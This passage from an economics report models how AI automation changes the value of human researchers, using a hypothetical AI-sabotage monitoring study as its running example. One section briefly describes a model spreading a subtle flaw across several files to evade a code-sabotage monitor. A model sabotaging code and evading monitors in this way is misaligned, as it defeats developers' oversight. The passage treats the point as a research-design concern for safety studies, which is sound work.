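They also argue that progress can more than double if AI picks much better experiments, even when half of researchers' time goes to implementation that AI does not speed up.

In the sabotage study, a better-chosen comparison might make the result clear enough that interpreting and checking it takes 10 days instead of 20. With implementation, running and writing ten times faster, the study then takes 36 days instead of 46, and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 2.5 to 3.3. If the better question also makes each study twice as valuable, the researcher produces 5.6 times as much value per day as at the start, even though people still choose the question, design the study and check the results.

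Newman answered that progress in AI is not simply the number of experiments times their quality, and that good choices cannot make up for every slow activity. This is true, and it rules out assuming a 2,000-fold gain from better choices alone. It is a less convincing argument against a two- or threefold gain, which is the size that matters for a study like this one.

Estimates of how much research would speed up with better choices of experiments are mostly guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to the choice of experiments. This is thin evidence, though it would be odd if skill at choosing experiments made no difference.

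Their method of multiplying separate gains is also unreliable. When they extended it to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a speedup of 417 times, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 times, based mainly on surveys. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and they have since published a new model.

Newman also expected AI to become good at running experiments well before it became good at choosing them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise think that running them is easier to automate. In their superhuman coder scenario, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents. Until AI catches up at choosing experiments, the gains from better choices depend on those scientists' judgment, and a poorly chosen question wastes far more machine work than it used to.

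## When does cheap AI labor make a human researcher more valuable?

A scientist who chooses experiments for a team of AI agents becomes more valuable as the team grows, but loses that advantage once AI can choose experiments just as well. Economists can describe both phases with one formula, in which automating more research tasks first raises the value of an extra researcher, often by a lot, and then lowers it.

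### How a lab divides tasks between people and AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In the paper's model, this takes two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and each unit of computing power has to deliver more work on the tasks AI can already do. (Better work counts as more work.)

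The lab in the model has L researchers and AI labor worth X researchers. People can do every task, and AI can do a share a of them. On a task that AI can do, human and AI labor simply add up. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, so tasks are complements. If the lab divides the work as well as possible, its research output R is

R = [a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

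as long as a is below X ÷ (L + X). Above this threshold, output is just L + X. With an elasticity of 0.5, the long formula shrinks to R = 1 ÷ (a²/X + (1 − a)²/L).

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, AI labor equivalent to another 1,000, and 100 equally important tasks. The threshold is then 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91%. If AI can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets AI labor equivalent to 20 researchers, while each of the other 50 gets only two people. Human work is scarce, so the lab keeps all its researchers on the tasks AI can't do.

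If AI can do 95 tasks, the same AI labor is equivalent to only 10.5 researchers per task, while the five human tasks would have 20 people each. The lab would do better by moving 45 people back to tasks that AI can also do, so that every task has the equivalent of 11 researchers. From then on, even though five tasks still need a person, hiring one more researcher helps exactly as much as buying AI labor equivalent to one researcher.

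Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, had derived the same formula for a whole economy, with capital in place of AI labor. They point out that the threshold depends only on the amount of each input, so strong complementarity between tasks does not delay reaching it.

### What one more researcher adds

Below the threshold, one can find the marginal product of a researcher by raising both sides of the formula to the power (σ−1)/σ and differentiating with respect to L. The result, which matches Korinek and Suh's expression for wages, is

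marginal product = [(1 − a) × R ÷ L]^(1/σ)

Automation has two opposing effects on the term in brackets. It raises output per researcher (R ÷ L), which is the productivity effect, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (1 − a), which is the displacement effect. The marginal product rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the human share shrinks. Above the threshold, the marginal product is exactly 1, the same as in a lab with no AI.

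The next table is this report's own calculation from the formula, not one of Tadepalli's results. It assumes 100 researchers, AI labor equivalent to 10,000 researchers, 100 tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. The last two columns show multiples of the values without AI.

| Tasks AI can do | Researchers per human task | AI labor per automated task | Research output | Value of one more researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
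| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 200 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 5 | 125 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 111 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| 95 | 20 | 105 | 86.8 | 18.8 |
| 99 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 100 | – | 101 (including one researcher) | 101 | 1 |

An extra researcher is worth about four times the original value when AI does half the tasks and about 30 times when it does 90%. Almost all of that gain disappears as AI takes over the next nine tasks, while output nearly doubles. Implementation, running and writing made up 60% of the work in the sabotage study. By this formula, automating them would make an extra researcher about six times as valuable, and automating interpreting and checking as well would raise that to about 19 times.

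When AI does 50% of the work, even unlimited AI labor would raise the value only from 3.9 to 4, because the human half is the bottleneck. When AI does 90%, it would raise the value from about 30 to 100.

The 30-fold figure assumes that ten people choosing research questions get ten times as much done as one, which seems optimistic. It also measures research output rather than progress. Tadepalli allows for duplication in parallel research, so doubling research output less than doubles progress. If progress grew only with the square root of output, the value of an extra researcher would still rise and then fall, but it would peak at about 4 times its pre-AI level and be only a tenth of its pre-AI level from 99% on.

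### What the peak depends on

The table below repeats the calculation with a higher elasticity and then with a tenth of the AI labor.

| Automated share | Elasticity 0.5, AI labor 100 times the human workforce | Elasticity 0.67, AI labor 100 times | Elasticity 0.5, AI labor 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 18.6 | 21.4 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 30.5 | 19.7 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 18.8 | 10.0 | 1 |
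| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Peak | 31, at 90% | 23, at 85% | 4.7, at 70% |
| Threshold | 99% | 99% | 91% |

A higher elasticity makes researchers more valuable early on, since AI's extra work on its own tasks makes up for more of what people don't get done. It also makes the peak earlier and lower. Tadepalli's baseline elasticity, 0.61, lies between the two values here. With a very low elasticity, researchers' value falls abruptly after the peak. In Korinek and Suh's example with an elasticity of 0.2 and ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

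The amount of AI labor matters more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value of an extra researcher peaks at an automated share of 1 − 1/√(1 + X/L), where X/L is the ratio of AI labor to the human workforce. When that ratio is large, the peak value is roughly a quarter of X/L times the original value. With AI labor equal to 1,000 times the human workforce, the peak would come at 97% automation, and an extra researcher would be worth about 270 times the original value.

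As in the earlier models, researchers can lose value when AI learns new tasks, but not when it gets cheaper at the ones it already does. When the automated share of tasks is above the threshold, more AI labor doesn't change researchers' value until there is enough of it to raise the threshold above that share. Researchers stay scarce at 90% automation if AI labor is equivalent to more than nine times the human workforce, but at 99% it must be equivalent to more than 99 times that workforce.

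Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, in which the lead can change. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and wages recover once there is enough capital. Something similar could happen in a research lab. Suppose a lab has AI labor equal to ten times its human workforce, and a new model raises the automated share of tasks from 70% to 95%. The value of an extra researcher falls from 4.7 to 1. If the AI then becomes ten times cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks, the value rises to 18.8.

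People can also keep labor scarce on purpose. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for humans although machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. A safety field might similarly require people to approve study designs and conclusions. In the first example, reserving 10% of tasks for people would hold the value of an extra researcher at about 30, but the lab would produce 45% less research than with full automation. That is a large loss if the only aim is to protect jobs. It might be justified if the human work catches errors that AI would miss, a benefit the formula leaves out.

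### Research assistants in economics

If researchers are still on the rising part of the curve, AI use should go together with more human help. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for this pattern in economics working papers, whose acknowledgements usually name the research assistants. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those disclosing AI use credited 0.55 more assistants, against an average of 0.83 on the other papers. The papers disclosing AI use were also about a tenth longer, mostly because of their appendices.

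The whole difference came from papers that used AI for operational work such as coding and data preparation. Papers that used it only for writing credited no more assistants than usual. Fourie explains this with a simple model in which assistant hours equal the hours per unit of work times the size of the study. AI cuts the hours per unit, but it also makes it practical to add extra datasets and checks. Total hours rise only if the study grows by a larger factor than the hours per unit shrink. Using AI to polish the text doesn't change the size of the study, so it shouldn't affect staffing.

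This fits complementarity but is far from proof. Disclosure is voluntary, and economists who keep careful records may be more likely to mention both their assistants and their AI tools. An ambitious project may also need more of both, without either causing the other. Acknowledgements also don't show whether an assistant worked for a week or a year. The trend over time may be more telling. In the institutional series, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while AI disclosure rose from zero to about one paper in six. By late 2026, at least, AI had not visibly removed assistants from economics papers, although the assistants may have been doing quite different work.

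### Wages when computing power can do everything

Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages without that assumption. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

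The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing. If the quantity of bottleneck work stays fixed while output grows without limit, its price must rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples are hospitality, the arts, customer support and possibly the work of academic economists.

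"Bottleneck" is a confusing name for this. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin say that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper wanted a different name, because they took a bottleneck to be a step that holds up production today. Benzell explains that in formulas like Tadepalli's, work is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense if the elasticity is one or less. By that definition, every research task in Tadepalli's model is a bottleneck.

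Restrepo proves that computing power eventually does some of every type of bottleneck work. If only people did one type, the amount of it done would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew, and moving some computing power to it would soon be worthwhile. Comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out of the work people do relatively best, because AI is much the larger trading partner, and when one partner is much larger than the other, it usually has to produce both goods.

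Once this has happened, human work and computing power add to each other, as they do beyond Tadepalli's threshold, instead of multiplying each other. A person's work is then worth as much as the computing power needed to reproduce it. People in supplementary work earn less than that, since otherwise AI would take over their work too. In the opening example, a day of research cost $1,000 from a person and $50 from AI. If AI could do the whole job at that price, a lab would pay a researcher no more than about $10,000 for a 200-day year.

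Labor's share of income falls to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all computers together now perform about 10^21, and that they could eventually perform 10^54.

Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. Workers could always move as a group to an AI-free zone and produce what they did before, so if an efficient economy keeps them elsewhere, they must produce at least as much where they are. This is also why the first table ends at 1 and not at zero. The result holds for workers as a whole, but a single occupation can still lose badly. Safety researchers also probably can't count on their work being left to humans as supplementary, because Restrepo lists reducing existential risks among the things computing power might go to first.

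The path wages take to that point depends on whether computing power or algorithms are the constraint. If computing power is scarce, employers automate each task only when that becomes worthwhile, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages move smoothly. If algorithms are the constraint, employers automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do then earn a large premium (in the research example, the difference between 30 and 1), and they lose it all at once when AI becomes able to do the last of those tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the second path looks more like the present, with AI's abilities advancing in leaps.

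### When AI does the science as well

Restrepo then adds scientific work, which produces no output itself but improves technology. Without AGI, the number of scientists limits how fast technology can advance, and ideas get harder to find as it does. With AGI, computing power can do all of the scientific bottleneck work. If computing power grows at a rate g, then in the long run

growth of technology = g ÷ β
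growth of output = g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 10% a year and β is 2, technology improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. Restrepo's formula for output also implies that production workers' wages rise with technology, by 5% a year in this example, so they keep growing while falling ever further behind output. Human scientists still add to knowledge, but only as much as a fixed quantity of computing power would, and that soon becomes a negligible part of the total.

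Growth speeds up in this model but does not explode, partly because Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each task settles at a final value, so research can't keep reducing it. Tadepalli assumes that research can reduce it forever, which is why runaway acceleration is possible in that model.

Restrepo also finds that an economy that starts behind the scientific frontier should at first give science a larger share of its computing power than it will in the long run. If employers followed this advice, AI would reach researchers' work before it reached many other jobs.

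### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their conference comment on the paper, doubt that computing power can replace all human work. For example, people watch athletes because the athletes are human. But they add that this matters little for growth, which can continue without limit when AI automates enough tasks, even if it doesn't automate them all. It matters more for the workers concerned. Few people value a safety study because a human carried it out, though a regulator might want a human to be answerable for the result.

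They also question whether output would double if labor and computing power doubled, since minerals and other scarce inputs might run short. The argument for an AI-free zone assumes that it would. Restrepo concedes that the zone would have to compete with AI for these inputs, but expects AI to increase their supply too. Benzell is more worried, and suggests that AI could use up the resources people need to produce anything. Research has a similar problem if experiments compete with AI labor for chips.

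Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power for granted. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. These figures are old and leave out the specialized chips that run AI, which have kept improving for longer, as they acknowledge. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate, which estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That study is weak evidence about research, where much of the work already happens on a computer and AI could be expensive and still cost less than a person paid $1,000 a day.

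Fradkin doubts that results about the infinitely distant future reveal much about the next hundred years, let alone a research career. Even if they did, Restrepo's conclusion that workers gain comes from comparing a fully automated economy with one that has no AI. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today start from partial automation, and that moving from there to full automation may well hurt them. The first table supports this. When AI can do half of a lab's tasks, an extra researcher is worth 3.9 times as much as without AI. When it can do 99%, an extra researcher is worth only as much as without AI, about three-quarters less than when it could do half.

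## What changes when one weak step can ruin a whole study?

In Tadepalli's model, better work is equivalent to more work, so a lab can make up for careless researchers by employing more of them. This often fails in a real study. If the team measuring missed sabotage has defined sabotage wrongly, ten more people reading transcripts won't fix the result. Economists model this kind of work as O-ring production, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others.

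### Kremer's O-ring model

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production as a series of tasks, any of which can go wrong. In the simplest version, each worker has a probability q of doing a task properly, and the product is worthless unless everyone succeeds:

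expected output = value of a flawless product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of the six steps in the sabotage study is sound 95% of the time, the whole study is sound 74% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure for the whole study rises to 94%. If five steps are sound 95% of the time and one is sound 50% of the time, the whole study is sound 39% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues' four stages multiply in the same way, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is again exactly one. But the quantities they multiply are productivities, which can grow tenfold, whereas a probability can't exceed one. If a lab has a 50% chance of a sound design and its code is already 95% reliable, it can't compensate for the design by making the code twice as reliable. It also can't compensate by adding more low-skill workers. *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the model, lists as a crucial assumption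 that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker.

Kremer showed that when one weak step can ruin a product, firms will put their most careful workers together. Suppose two people get a task right 90% of the time, two others manage 60%, and each pair makes one two-step product. Two matched pairs together make 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 good products on average, while two mixed pairs make only 1.08. Wages and output therefore rise steeply with skill. The same logic applies to a lab's AI tools, since reliable code is worth most to a team that has designed its study well.

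### What happens to the tasks that people keep

Kremer's workers have a fixed level of skill. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead let quality depend on how much time a worker gives to each task. The Substack essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out their assumptions. A worker has h hours to spread over n tasks, and

output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

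quality of a task done by hand = a × hours spent on it

where a is the worker's productivity. For any task, the employer can instead rent a machine that delivers quality θ at a cost of r. The worker then spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents, for example, can think harder about strategy.

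Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the worker's time it gets, and output is the product of the four qualities. Without machines, each task gets a quarter of the time, so output is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. If a machine takes over one task and does it with quality θ, the other three each get a third of the time, and output is θ × (1/3)³, or θ/27. This is higher than 1/256 when θ is above 27/256, or about 0.11. The worker's own quality at that task was 0.25, so a machine can raise output even if it is less than half as good as the worker.

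The table shows output as a multiple of what the person produced without machines.

| Machine quality (θ) | One task automated | Two | Three | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 92 | 442 | 531 |

Automating a second task raises output if θ is above 0.15, and automating a third does so if θ is above 0.25. For the last task, θ must be above 1, because by then the person spends all their time on it and does it four times as well as at the start. In *Import AI 440*, Clark (2026) quotes the paper's description of this as a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks.

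The multiples in the table are far too large to expect in practice. They depend on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality, which is true of few research tasks. If quality grew only with the square root of time, the barrier would still rise, but much less steeply. The first machine would have to be 65% as good as the person originally was, instead of 42%, and the last machine twice as good, instead of four times.

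### Rent, wages and the last task

These thresholds compare output alone, and Gans and Goldfarb's employer also has to pay for machines and people.

Employers may automate several tasks at once because of the rent on machines. Suppose the researcher's work was worth $200,000 a year before automation and each machine costs $400,000 a year to rent. At a machine quality of 0.28, automating one task adds about $330,000 of output, which doesn't cover the rent. Automating two adds about $804,000, slightly more than the $800,000 rent for two machines. Even if AI improved smoothly, this lab would automate nothing until quality reached 0.28 and would then automate two tasks together. In general, automating one task changes what the employer gains by automating another, so a lab that evaluates AI one task at a time can wrongly reject a profitable combination.

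Wages matter most for the last task, because automating it saves the whole salary. With three tasks already automated, replacing the person reduces output from θ³ to θ⁴, a fractional loss of 1 − θ. Leaving rent aside, the lab should keep the person only if their pay is less than that fraction of output. If the researcher still earns the original $200,000, the machine needs a quality of about 0.996 to replace them, so the threshold of 1 is nearly right. But if the researcher receives half the value of the output, a quality of 0.5 is enough.

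Gans and Goldfarb's result that labor income can rise under partial automation therefore holds only up to a point. With three tasks automated, the most the lab would pay the researcher is 16 times the value of the original output at a machine quality of 0.5, and 27 times at 0.75. This maximum then falls to 2.5 times at 0.99 and to nothing at 1. Actual pay could be much lower if many other people can do the remaining task. Gans also warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the employer's alternative to a worker improves, even though the worker's contribution may still be growing.

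Researchers' value also rises and then falls in Tadepalli's model, but there it falls because AI learns to do more tasks. In this case the lab has given AI no new tasks, and researchers lose value because AI is getting better at the one task they still do.

### Why exposure scores mislead

Economists often measure a job's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could help with. The best-known estimate, by Eloundou and coauthors in 2023, is that about 19% of US workers might see at least half of their tasks affected. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Many readers misread such figures as the share of a job that would disappear.

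In the four-task job, automating three tasks gives an exposure of 75%, yet the person's work may become many times more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. This holds as long as a human still does at least one task. But the same indices can understate the effect of automating the last task, since going from 75% to 100% may eliminate the person's job.

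Employers also have a stronger reason to automate the last task than the first. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The employer still has to pay the worker's salary if 19 other tasks need the worker, but saves it if this was the only task left. One reader inferred that such jobs would disappear abruptly, after a long period in which the people doing them became more and more valuable. This seems right if the same kind of general-purpose AI that automates the other tasks can also automate the last one, and less so if the last one needs a separate breakthrough.

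The evidence for the focus mechanism is so far mostly examples. Gans and Goldfarb point to bank tellers, whose jobs shifted toward dealing with customers when cash machines spread, and whose employment did not collapse. But Gans notes that demand for banking services may have grown at the same time, so the example can't isolate the effect of focus. He wants researchers to record how much time workers spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, along with the quality of the remaining work. Such data would show whether workers put the time they save into the tasks they keep.

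The model also assumes that people lose nothing by giving up a task. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes instead that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a linked group then has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect. In an experiment, for example, the person who wrote the scoring code may have a better idea of where it might break than a colleague who sees only the results.

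### Handing a whole run of steps to AI

Gans and Goldfarb ignore the order in which people do tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, make order the center of their model. A firm can do each step by hand, or have AI do it and a person check the output. It can also hand AI a chain of adjacent steps and check only the final output. If the output is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again until a person accepts it, which gives

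expected human time for a chain = time for one check ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where the q's are AI's success rates at the steps. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no extra checks along the way. The model treats the AI's own work as free.

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Human time by hand | Human time per AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
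| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it gives only the third to AI, and the total cost is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds about 26% of the time. The firm then needs about 3.9 attempts on average, each with a check that costs 4, for a total of 15.6. AI does the second step in this chain even though it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person would do it for less if it were assigned separately. The firm accepts the failures because using a person for the second step would break the chain and lose the savings on the first step.

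The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In another example, two of four steps suit AI fairly well. If they are next to each other, the firm chains them and the work takes 24.2 units of human time. If the other steps separate them, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28. Small improvements in AI can therefore have no effect until one of them makes a long chain worthwhile.

Demirer and colleagues compared this with data on which work tasks people have AI carry out, taken partly from Anthropic's records of how people use its models. The steps given to AI cluster together far more than they would by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, they are also more likely to go to AI where the neighboring steps do. This is reasonable support for chaining, but it is correlational. A language model generated the order of tasks for one of the two main datasets, though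 the results were similar in the other, which used sequences that practitioners had documented.

In the sabotage study, the step of interpreting and checking results comes between running the experiments and writing the paper. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time at implementation, 95% at running the experiments, 40% at interpretation and 95% at writing. If a person checks the code and runs in 4 days, interprets the results by hand in 20 and checks the AI's draft in 1, each study takes about 26 days, allowing for retries. If AI instead does all four steps and a person spends 4 days checking each finished paper, 32% of attempts succeed and each study takes about 12 days on average. Chaining therefore gives a lab a strong reason to hand interpretation to AI while AI is still bad at it.

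### Errors that a check can catch

The 12 days depend on the person rejecting every bad paper. Demirer and colleagues' model makes this assumption throughout, and it is probably the hardest one to defend for research. If a check misses a fraction m of bad outputs and never rejects a good one, the share of accepted outputs that are sound is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

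| Success rate of one attempt | Check catches nothing | Catches 50% of bad outputs | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

If the person checking the sabotage papers catches 80% of the bad ones, about 29% of the papers the lab accepts are wrong. The lab has saved 14 or more days per study, but these errors won't appear in its records.

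If a lab can check results well enough, many cheap attempts can replace one skilled worker, which breaks the assumption behind Kremer's model. Code that crashes or fails a test is easy to reject, so a lab can use an AI that often gets it wrong. Without an effective check, later attempts are no more trustworthy than the first. Repetition can even make matters worse if the lab keeps the attempt with the most striking result.

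Errors in a safety study's threat model, its account of who or what might cause harm and how, are especially hard to catch. Suppose a study of a monitor for code sabotage assumes that a model would insert obvious flaws into single files, when a real saboteur would spread a subtle flaw across several. The experiment will run without problems, but it won't show whether the monitor catches realistic sabotage. A flawed measurement can do similar damage. If the scoring code counts an alert as a success even when it points to harmless code, the monitor will look better than it is. Either error can make the study worse than no study, since its results might lead a developer to rely on the monitor.

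This favors keeping strong people on choosing the question, designing the study and interpreting the results. Suppose a strong designer gets the design right 95% of the time, a weak one 60%, and every other step goes right 95% of the time. The strong designer raises the chance of a sound study from 46.4% to 73.5%, a gain of 27 percentage points. If AI raises implementation, running and writing to 99%, the gain grows to 31 points. If AI does those steps right only 80% of the time, the gain shrinks to 16 points, because bugs ruin many well-designed studies. Better AI therefore makes good design more valuable per study. If AI also lets the lab finish more studies, as in the earlier examples, the lab needs more good design.

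Some weak steps don't ruin a study. A badly written paper can still contain a sound result, and other groups may find a mistake the original team missed. The O-ring model describes a single study better than the whole field, where several imperfect studies can correct one another unless they all adopt the same threat model.

### Once AI is better at every step

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, strong AI performance on the other steps protects people at the last human step, but it also makes keeping them there more harmful once AI does that step better. Suppose people do each of the six steps soundly 95% of the time and AI does so 99% of the time. A study is then sound 74% of the time if people do every step, 90% if a person does only the design, and 94% if AI does everything. Keeping the person lowers the chance of a sound study by about four percentage points. If the other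 five steps were each sound only 80% of the time, keeping the person would lower it by just over one point. So the better AI is at the other steps, the more a lab gains by replacing a person whom AI outperforms.

These figures assume that mistakes at different steps are independent. If one AI designs the study and also checks it, the same misconception can affect both steps, but a person who makes different mistakes might catch it. In that case, a lab could sensibly keep a human checker who is less accurate than the AI.

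The lab would also have to know that AI had become better at design. It can test an implementation and count the failures, but it often can't tell a good threat model from a bad one until much later, if at all, so it also struggles to measure how often AI gets them right. A lab could easily keep people on design after AI has surpassed them, or hand it over too early because the AI's mistakes look convincing.

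## What if computing power or waiting time is the scarce input?

A lab with a good question, a sound design and thousands of AI workers still has to run the experiment. In AI research, that usually means training or testing a model, which takes chips and time. Most of the economic models so far include only human and AI labor, and Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

### Two uses for the same chips

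*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human labor, inference computing power and experiment computing power as separate inputs to AI research. Inference computing power runs trained models, including AI workers. Experiment computing power trains and tests models to find out whether an idea works.

They cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. They found no data on how much went to running AI workers, but that amount has certainly grown. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing power used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research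 agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

Suppose each sabotage study needs 1,000 chip-hours of experiments, and the lab gets 20,000 chip-hours a year. The lab can finish only 20 studies a year, even if it has enough people and AI labor for 40. Adding another researcher or AI worker doesn't increase that number. If the AI workers run on the same 20,000 chip-hours, adding more of them reduces the number of studies.

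In practice, a team with plenty of labor can get more out of its chips by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much this matters, using a formula like Jones's with two equally weighted inputs:

speed of progress = [½ × (computing power)^θ + ½ × labor^θ]^(1/θ)

The table holds computing power fixed. The last column is Forethought's, and the others follow from the formula.

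| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

The elasticity in the second row is close to an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that elasticity, once a lab has 100 times as much labor, an extra researcher adds only about 1% as much as at the start.

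Forethought expects the elasticity in AI research to lie between 0.83 and 1. Estimates from other industries come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which has no close parallel in manufacturing. These are good reasons to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies to AI research, but they don't establish a different one. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies were asked about a 900-fold increase in research labor, and their main expectation was that computing power for experiments would be a bottleneck.

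### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. If companies minimize their costs, then

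ln(research computing power ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Their second specification assumes that researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power of its training runs.

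| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price relative to wages | Fell | Rose |
| Share of spending, relative to wages | Rose | Rose |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two specifications give opposite answers because the prices moved in opposite directions. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which happens when the cheaper input can replace the other one. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and a growing share of spending on an input whose price is rising suggests complements. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.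 An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs in 2024. The two sources probably separate research from training differently, but the gap shows how little anyone outside the companies knows. The first estimate is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but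 one result is 0.89, and a value below one means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it uses little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency. However, Forethought points out that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero.

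### Later estimates

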